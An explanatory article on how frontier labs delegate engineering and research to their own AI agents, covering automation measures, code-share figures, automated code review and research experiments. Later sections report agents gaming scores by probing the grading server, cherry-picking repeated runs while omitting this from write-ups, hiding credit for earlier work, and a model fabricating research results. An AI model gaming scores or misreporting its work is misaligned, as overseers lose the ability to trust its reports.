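# How frontier AI labs use their own AI agents for research and internal operations

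## What it means for an AI lab to hand work to its own agents

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They sell these models to the public and also use them in-house, increasingly as agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run code, and reacting to the results. Some of the in-house work is ordinary company business, such as contracts and recruiting. The rest is AI research and development, which covers all the work of making a new model, so the agents help build the models that will replace them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) connects this practice to the idea of self-improving machines, which scientists were speculating about decades before any lab could try it.

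### From one model to the next

A lab's staff develop a new model in stages that overlap and repeat. They gather and filter data. They test ideas on small models, which take less compute to train, and keep the ones that look likely to work at full size. Then they train the large model on thousands of chips, first to predict text (pre-training) and afterwards to follow instructions, reason and use tools (post-training). They test the model throughout, then deploy it on servers for customers to use.

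Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay with data up to May 2026, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Suppose a team suspects that more mathematical text in the training data would improve a model's reasoning. Deciding whether to test the idea, and on how large a model, is research. Building the filter that finds the text, launching the runs and keeping the chips in use is engineering. Judging whether a small gain in the scores is real or noise is research. Often the same person does all of it.

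Anthropic reports that Claude can do parts of both engineering and research. Claude can find its own method for solving a vague engineering problem, and it can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But Anthropic says Claude falls well short of people at choosing the goal in both kinds of work.

### From copied snippets to delegation

Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code and documents by hand, much as people do at any technology company. After chatbots arrived, an engineer would describe what a piece of code should do, copy the few lines the chatbot returned into an editor, and run them. If the program failed, the engineer copied the error message back into the chat and asked again. This limited how much the chatbot could help, because a person had to copy everything between the chat and the editor.

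In 2025, coding agents removed the need for engineers to carry code and error messages back and forth between a model and their own files. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview that February. OpenAI's is called Codex. A coding agent opens and edits files, runs the program, reads the error and tries again, so an engineer could now hand over a whole file or bug.

By 2026 agents could run code for hours and pass parts of a job to other agents. An engineer might ask one agent why a new model scores badly on some test. That agent can start several more, have each check one possible explanation, and combine their findings. The engineer sees the result, and perhaps a question or two along the way. Anthropic's timeline has one further, undated stage, in which agents build and train models themselves.

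### Epoch AI's task list and automation scale

A timeline like this is too coarse to show which parts of the job agents have taken over. In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI proposed a more detailed breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its closest entry to a frontier-lab researcher includes tasks so broad that they would fit almost anyone who works with computers, so Denain, Kwon and Ho wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks. They split a task when they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times.

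Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each phase has subcategories. Those under "run" are monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to customers stable. Monitoring includes noticing that a training run has gone wrong and restoring it.

Each task also gets an automation level from 0 to 5. The left-hand columns of the table below paraphrase Epoch AI's definitions of the levels. The rest of the table illustrates them with a made-up example, in which a training run on several thousand chips crashes at two in the morning and has to be repaired.

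| Level | What AI does | The repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | The engineer on call reads the logs, finds a faulty chip, takes it out of service and restarts the run from the last saved copy of the model. |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, at the margin | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means, then does the same work as before. |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | A model condenses the logs and drafts a script to search them. The engineer chooses what to look for and checks everything. |
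| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | The engineer names three suspects. An agent tests each one and writes a patch. The engineer decides which result to believe and fits the pieces together. |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request | The engineer writes "the run crashed, find out why and fix it". The agent investigates and proposes a repair, and the engineer corrects its course if necessary and approves the restart. |
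| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash, finds the cause, restarts the run and checks that it is healthy. The engineer sleeps. |

The largest change for the engineer comes between levels 3 and 4, when the agent takes over the planning and the engineer judges the results.

Anthropic describes an incident that resembles level 4. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic chose the story as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often agents succeed at such work. OpenAI's figures are more useful for judging that. According to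 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but did considerably worse at launching them, a difference that a single rating for "training models" would have hidden.

The scale's ratings are the three researchers' own judgment, which they call quite subjective, and Epoch AI published them in a newsletter that gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's. The list also describes how people do research now. Agents that communicate differently may never need to write a memo, and the list would miss AI progress that comes by a route unlike today's research.

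### Usage, automation, uplift and acceleration

Labs publish many figures about their agents, and readers easily confuse four quantities: how much the agents run, what share of the tasks they do, how much more each person produces, and how much faster AI progresses.

Usage is the easiest to count. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the hours of interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. At OpenAI, researchers' median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, since an agent that spends all night on a wrong idea adds as many hours and dollars as one that succeeds.

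Automation is the share of tasks that agents complete, or the level they reach on them. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This figure counts every task equally, but the tasks left to people may be the slowest or the most important.

Uplift is the ratio of what a person produces with AI to what they would produce without it in the same time. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median answer was about 4. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes some of the extra work people do only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that software developers can overestimate how much AI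 helps them. A trial that let people use AI on some tasks but not on comparable ones, then compared the results, would give firmer evidence than a poll. A LessWrong discussion of *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* suggests measuring engineers' productivity this way, and treats how that productivity relates to the pace of AI progress as a further question.

Acceleration is how many times faster a lab's overall AI progress moves because of AI. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate it. Its best guess was that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, perhaps 1.3 to 3 times as fast, on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez goes through the finding in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR attributed most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI, so acceleration in the strict sense is a little smaller. Outsiders cannot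 fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Amdahl's law

A fourfold uplift need not produce a fourfold acceleration, because a lab also spends time on things its agents do not hurry. Chips take as long as they take to finish a training run. Colleagues have to review code. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of the effect. Let f be the share of the original time that goes on work AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f, and the rest now takes f / s. Therefore:

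speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If agents make 90 days of a 100-day project go ten times faster, those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 19 days, which is only about 5.3 times faster. Because the 10 unchanged days are now more than half of the project, speeding up the agents' part further saves less and less time. Even if that part took no time at all, the whole project would be only ten times faster.

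If agents did only 26% of the work but did it instantly, a 100-day project would still take 74 days, a speedup of about 1.35. The 26% comes from Anthropic's automation index, which put that share of the company's AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The 1.35 is not an estimate of Anthropic's actual speedup. Level 4 work still takes some of a supervisor's time, which would lower the figure, and help at levels 2 and 3 speeds up much of the remaining 74%, which would raise it. The work done at level 4 also may not have accounted for 26% of the days.

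The same formula can link uplift to acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that people's work takes half of the time between two models and waiting for chips takes the other half. A fourfold uplift in people's work then gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. Employees could truthfully report that they produce four times as much while the next model arrives only 1.6 times as fast.

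Anthropic has seen Amdahl's law in practice. Once agents wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. If a lab automates review too, f rises and the bottleneck can move again. The formula also assumes a fixed job, but staff give agents work that nobody would otherwise have done, and they can rearrange their research to suit what agents do quickly. Amdahl's law is best used to check large claims. Anyone who infers a tenfold overall acceleration from a tenfold gain in coding has to explain what happened to the rest of the work.

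### Time horizon and the self-improvement loop

Time horizon, another widely quoted measure, describes a model rather than the lab that uses it. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

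A 27-hour horizon describes how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works, and the model can still fail at shorter tasks. The figure also doesn't carry over directly to work inside a lab. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the agents' favour. He put benchmark-based estimates at the same success rate 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the code may be several times faster. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general capability index, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Correcting for both problems probably wouldn't close the gap, which fits Epoch AI's complaint that benchmarks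 leave out much of what makes research hard, such as juggling several projects with no clear test of success.

These measures attract so much attention because the practice might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each better system speeds up the next improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate sharply. Whether the loop would speed up or die out depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find, which economists express in a growth equation for AI progress. Epoch AI adds that, depending on the definition, an explosion could begin well before AI research is fully automated, since agents would already be helping researchers substantially.

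## Anthropic: engineering work done by Claude

Code is the easiest part of a lab's work to count, because the tools engineers use to share it record every change. An engineer edits a separate copy of the code, then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared codebase. Automatic tests run on the changes and, traditionally, a colleague reads them. If they pass, someone merges them, and they can go into production, the systems that customers and staff use. *When AI builds itself* gives Anthropic's fullest account of how much of this work Claude now does.

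### Claude's share of the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines merged to production and credits Claude with those that its software can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include some that Claude wrote but the software couldn't trace, as well as code that other programs generated automatically, so people typed only some of them.

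Anthropic's measure can understate Claude's share of merged code. In a hypothetical batch of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 86, other programs generated 8, and people typed 6. If the software traces only 82 of Claude's lines to it, the measure gives 82%. But Claude wrote about 93% of the 92 lines that came from either Claude or a person. The measure could also overstate Claude's share if it counts lines that an engineer later rewrote, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it treats those.

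Anthropic's leaders usually say Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code because they include scripts and experimental code, much of which engineers never merge. An engineer might have Claude write a script to draw one chart, then delete the script.

In 2025, people disagreed about how much of Anthropic's code was written by AI because they defined the share differently. In March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines on average across the company, based partly on private conversations with employees. Redwood thought the figure would be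 closer to 90% if it included scripts that ran only once.

Two less precise figures followed in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, put the share of code written by Claude across the company at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gave a range of 70–90% across teams, but it counted code written with Claude Code's assistance, which could include code that an engineer partly typed.

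The newest figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Infobae notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't disclose how much of the code reaches production without human edits. Some of the apparent rise since May may therefore come from a change in what was measured.

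Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to publish the share somewhere official, with a precise account of the method. A stock prospectus is official, and investors can sue over false statements in one, but Anthropic explained its method better in a footnote to the earlier essay.

### Lines per engineer

Anthropic reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

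Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025 at the start of the same essay. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, used that baseline on a podcast, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Technical Expert* (2026). The 2024 baseline makes more sense because output was already rising in 2025.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. An engineer can improve a program by deleting 200 lines. Claude can produce a long solution where a short one would do, or build a tool that saves one person ten minutes. Anthropic adds that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have no direct reason to inflate the count.

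How much the growth in lines of code overstates the productivity gain depends on what the extra code is worth. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, and guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code. A reader expected at least a fourfold gain, replying that engineers are responsible for what they merge, so a gain as small as Redwood's guess would mean the quality of merged code had fallen badly. But high standards for merging don't guarantee that the extra code is valuable, because well-written code can still do something that hardly matters. In the March 2026 poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, half the later growth in lines of code.

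Anthropic's reported growth in engineering output is smaller when measured in pull requests than in lines of code. In January, the company reported that engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day as Claude Code spread through the company. Two months later, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, or tripled. The two periods may not match exactly, but the figures would be consistent if the average pull request had become nearly twice as long.

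The figure in the share filing is far larger. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. This may not be comparable with the eightfold figure, which covers code merged by the typical engineer. The newer figure covers code "contributed", and it is an average, which a few people who each run many agents can pull up. If the two are comparable, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter.

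The filing's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 90% of 45 times the old volume, the other 10% would still be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing that much. Either Claude's true share is well above 90%, or much of the remainder comes from generated files and lines that the tracing missed. In both cases, the count is a poor measure of how much useful software a person produces.

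Output per engineer also leaves out the cost of the agents. Rai reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding share-based pay, in April 2026. By September this usage was worth more than 250 times as much as in January. Customer prices are higher than Anthropic's own costs would normally be, and the usage includes experiments and data processing as well as coding. Even so, some of the apparent gain in output per engineer comes from engineers using much more computing power.

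The surge extends beyond Anthropic. GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. Anthropic notes that by mid-2026, GitHub was recording 275 million a week.

### How often Claude succeeds

More code is useful only if it works, so Anthropic evaluates Claude Code sessions, in which an employee works with the agent. It sorts them by difficulty into trivial, routine and substantial tasks and open-ended problems. Open-ended problems have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A separate Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

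Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Employees had also been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks.

The 50-point rise is better supported than the 76% figure itself. A judge that was equally lenient throughout would inflate both the earlier and the later figure, so leniency alone can't easily explain the rise. But because the judge assesses only the session, it may count a session as a success when a bug is found later, or when the employee barely read the result and so didn't correct it. Employees also choose what to give Claude, and they may have become better at picking problems it can solve. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

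Code also has to be clear enough for another engineer to build on, and Anthropic relies on its staff's opinions to judge this. Many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Anthropic expected Claude's code to be better than human code within a year.

### The crashing jobs and the 800 fixes

The crash that hit tens of thousands of training jobs, described earlier, is Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem. A training job starts with many environment settings, switches that control how its software behaves, and an upgrade can cause trouble with any of them. Claude tested them one at a time. Changing several at once would have been quicker but wouldn't have shown which change stopped the crashes.

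The cause turned out to be a debugging flag, a switch that engineers normally use to investigate faults. Claude could produce the crash reliably with the flag, so coincidence was an unlikely explanation. A careful engineer would have followed much the same procedure, but more slowly. The problem was vague at the start, but it suited an agent well because each test showed clearly whether the job crashed. Many problems in a lab can't be tested so quickly or with such certainty.

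In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of API errors by a factor of one thousand. The errors had many small causes and occurred when customers' programs sent requests to Claude through the API, an interface between pieces of software.

The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That comes to a little more than one working day per fix, which is plausible for someone who must first understand a colleague's code. Anthropic points out that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

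Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. It would probably never have assigned an engineer to the job, so the four years of work shouldn't be counted as time saved. The value of the fixes lies in having fewer errors, which may be worth more or less than four years' salary. The fixes also show how lines of code can increase faster than productivity, even when every line is useful, since the tasks that people had put off for years were often the less important ones.

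### Claude Tag

An engineer usually starts each Claude Code job, but Claude Tag, an agent Anthropic released in June 2026, can also start jobs itself. It joins a team's Slack channels, where anyone in the channel can give it work or redirect it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on both products, explained that a team can tell Claude Tag once to watch a channel for bug reports, and it will then open a pull request to fix each bug and alert the engineer who last worked on that part of the code.

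In June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) stated that the company's internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of its product team's code. In early July, Wu gave the same percentage for pull requests. The two claims aren't equivalent. A pull request can contain one line or several thousand, so an agent that handles many small bugs will have a larger share of pull requests than of lines. Wu told Willison that the figure covered only product engineering, not all of Anthropic. Staff still preferred Claude Code for their most complex tasks, where they wanted to go back and forth with the agent.

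The 65% also includes jobs that people asked for in the chat, so it doesn't measure how much Claude does unprompted. When Claude Tag does act on a bug report by itself, it comes close to level 5 on Epoch AI's automation scale, at least until the review. The reviewer may then be the first person to think about the change, whereas an engineer who writes a change, or directs Claude to write it, has thought about it before a colleague sees it.

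### Why human review became the bottleneck

Reviewing code takes time roughly in proportion to the amount of code. Suppose that in 2024 each engineer merged 100 lines a day and spent an hour reading 100 lines by a colleague. At eight times the output, each engineer would have 800 lines to read, which would take eight hours at the same pace and leave no time to direct Claude or decide what it should build. The engineers have to read less carefully, let changes wait, or delegate some of the reading.

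By March 2026, when output per engineer had only tripled, Anthropic's developers were already stretched thin and skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely, according to the company. Only 16% of pull requests received substantive comments, though some of the others no doubt needed none. By June, Fung was saying that coding was no longer the bottleneck, according to 24/7 Wall St. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

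### The automated reviewer

Anthropic also uses Claude to review code. When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel. They then check the suspected bugs, discard false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The engineer gets one summary comment and notes beside the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and large or complex changes get more agents. Customers who buy the service typically pay $15–25 per review. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, lists logic errors, security holes and regressions (changes that break working code) among the faults the agents look for.

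After Anthropic began using its Claude-based code reviewer on nearly every pull request, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer fixed the problem before merging and said they wouldn't have noticed it themselves.

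These results come from the announcement of a product that Anthropic sells. An engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may not mark it as incorrect, so the true rate of false alarms could be above 1%. The figures also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

The best evidence on automated code review comes from a test on old code. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached production. That would be a real gain, since all of these bugs had got past Anthropic's normal checks. But Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer flagged in the same test. It also describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the result may not carry over to code written by Claude, because Claude and the reviewer could share the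 same blind spots.

In March, Anthropic said that a human still decided whether to approve each pull request. By July, Claude was doing the whole review of some changes to the outer layers of Claude Code, with no human approval. Important parts of the product, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), have a code owner, a person who must approve any change. Wu told Willison that code owners still check all changes to the core of the product by hand.

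Anthropic took more than six months to get this far. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then looked for files where the automated reviewer was catching every issue and stopped requiring human review there. When a change causes an incident, the team adjusts the reviewer to catch that kind of fault and adds the change to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer must pass. This should keep updates from bringing back weaknesses the team has fixed. Wu said the aim was to remove the need for people in the process entirely.

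The gradual approach is sensible, and a reviewer that misses many of the bugs behind serious incidents may still be good enough for the code for a minor menu. But when the team judged that Claude caught every issue in a file, it could count only the issues that someone had noticed, and human reviewers had noticed some of those. In files that humans no longer review, a bug that Claude misses may stay hidden until something breaks.

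## Whole research projects given to agents

Research is harder to delegate than a bug fix, which an engineer can often check within hours. Somebody has to decide what to try, when to give up and whether the results mean anything. In April 2026, Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude agents running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The agents far outscored two human researchers, but Anthropic had chosen the problem because it suited automation.

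### A weak model that teaches a stronger one

People may one day have to train AI models more capable than themselves. They wouldn't always be able to tell good answers from bad ones, so some of their feedback would be wrong. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem with two existing models. The weaker one stands in for people and labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and the stronger one learns from those labels. The aim is a training method that makes the stronger model perform as well as if every label had been correct.

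Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The weak and strong models were small, freely available ones from the Qwen family, and their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score, called performance gap recovered, compares a method's result with two reference points:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

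The weak floor is the weak model's performance on its own, and the strong ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model picks the preferred answer 60% of the time, and the strong model would do so 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75, of the gap.

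Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap, which in this example would mean an accuracy of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would mean an accuracy of 79.4%. Their work took five days and a total of 800 agent hours, and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

Each agent had its own workspace, the humans' code, and tools for training models. It could send its predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and downloaded each other's code. Nobody told them how to organise the work, and they typically ran a small experiment before committing to full training. Agents had done worse in earlier trials, when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps.

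One of their methods, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched those of examples the strong model treated as similar. If the weak model had labelled an example differently from most of its close neighbours, the label was more likely to be wrong, so the method tended to drop that example.

The human score is a weak baseline. The two researchers tuned methods that others had already published and, assuming normal working hours, spent roughly 100 hours between them, an eighth of the agents' total. The agents also started from what the humans had built. Nobody measured how well the same two people would have scored after another week working on their own methods.

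People also chose the problem, prepared the data and designed the score. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions all settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost triple the human score. The directions therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the final 0.97. When the researchers instead had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, the results were much worse. Many of the ideas were alike, and others sounded principled but didn't work.

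### Gamed scores and a failed transfer

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding tasks, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program. Some extracted correct answers from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this. Limiting submissions didn't stop it unless the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

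Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But allowing unlimited queries to the server inflates scores even for entries that didn't cheat. The agents chose their methods partly by their results on the same test that produced the 0.97, so some of that figure is probably luck.

Tests on new kinds of data are more informative. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second method they tested recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

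The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. It relied on the strong model's existing preference between the two answers to spot the weak teacher's mistakes, but on the production data these preferences were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, by asking only for a one-word choice between A and B.

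This failure is weak evidence about the agents' best work. Anthropic calls the method their most effective in its summary, but according to the technical write-up, the method had scored 0.78, well below the best. The highest-scoring method may never have been tested in production. Still, Wen and colleagues think the failure reflects a general tendency of the agents' ideas to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked on. An agent that looks only for a higher score has no reason to prefer an idea that will also work elsewhere.

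### Faster training code and the next step

Anthropic also runs a narrower test with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

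The speedup depends heavily on how much time the starting code wastes, and Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 doesn't apply to real training. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from frontier training code, so there is less left to gain. The human figure also comes from a single working day at most, and a person could do better with more time. The rise from 3 to 52 is more meaningful, since Anthropic ran the same test each time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in a similar way, proposing programs and keeping those that score well on an automatic test.

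Anthropic's other test measured judgment. From research sessions in early 2026, it collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. It preferred the choice made by the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

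Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone astray, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly at one decision in five, and these two rates applied to all their decisions, the model's choice would win about 29% of the time:

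0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% = 28.8%

Researchers would have to go wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions for the model to win half the time. Hindsight may also exaggerate the difference between the two sets, because the judge knew where the human's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. An untried suggestion can easily look better than a known mistake and worse than a known success. Claude could still be valuable as a second opinion if researchers can tell when to listen to it.

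### A training method the agents couldn't match

Two models did much worse when they had to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation that gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The agents had to invent and implement a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That technique came out too recently for either model to have learned about it in training.

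GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both agents overstated what they had achieved. Training involves chance, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. A useless method that averages 60 points might score 59 on one run and 61 on the next. Anyone who runs it ten times and reports only the best result will seem to have found an improvement. Both agents did this, and their transcripts show that they recognised it would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups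 explained the new techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

OpenAI had already found similar behaviour. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, in its safety documentation for the model, the company acknowledged cases of "fabricating research results". METR tested the model before its release and detected so much cheating that it couldn't settle on a time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Such behaviour reduces the value of delegating research, since someone has to check everything the agent reports.

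The comparison with the human method is harsh, however, because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked, and many capable people given the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good. Epoch AI has reported on only one such method so far. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's researchers have in-house, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

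Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Even an agent that Epoch AI gave the paper fell short, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle. A promising method often fails at first because of a badly chosen setting or a coding mistake, and the researcher has to judge whether to keep going.

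### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that had no automatic score: the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was whether researchers can separate a chatbot's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed.

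For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, a separate budget for chips and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed each paper and scored it from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the personality paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline and to ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than the researchers' colleagues had expected. Nine of the 11 surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

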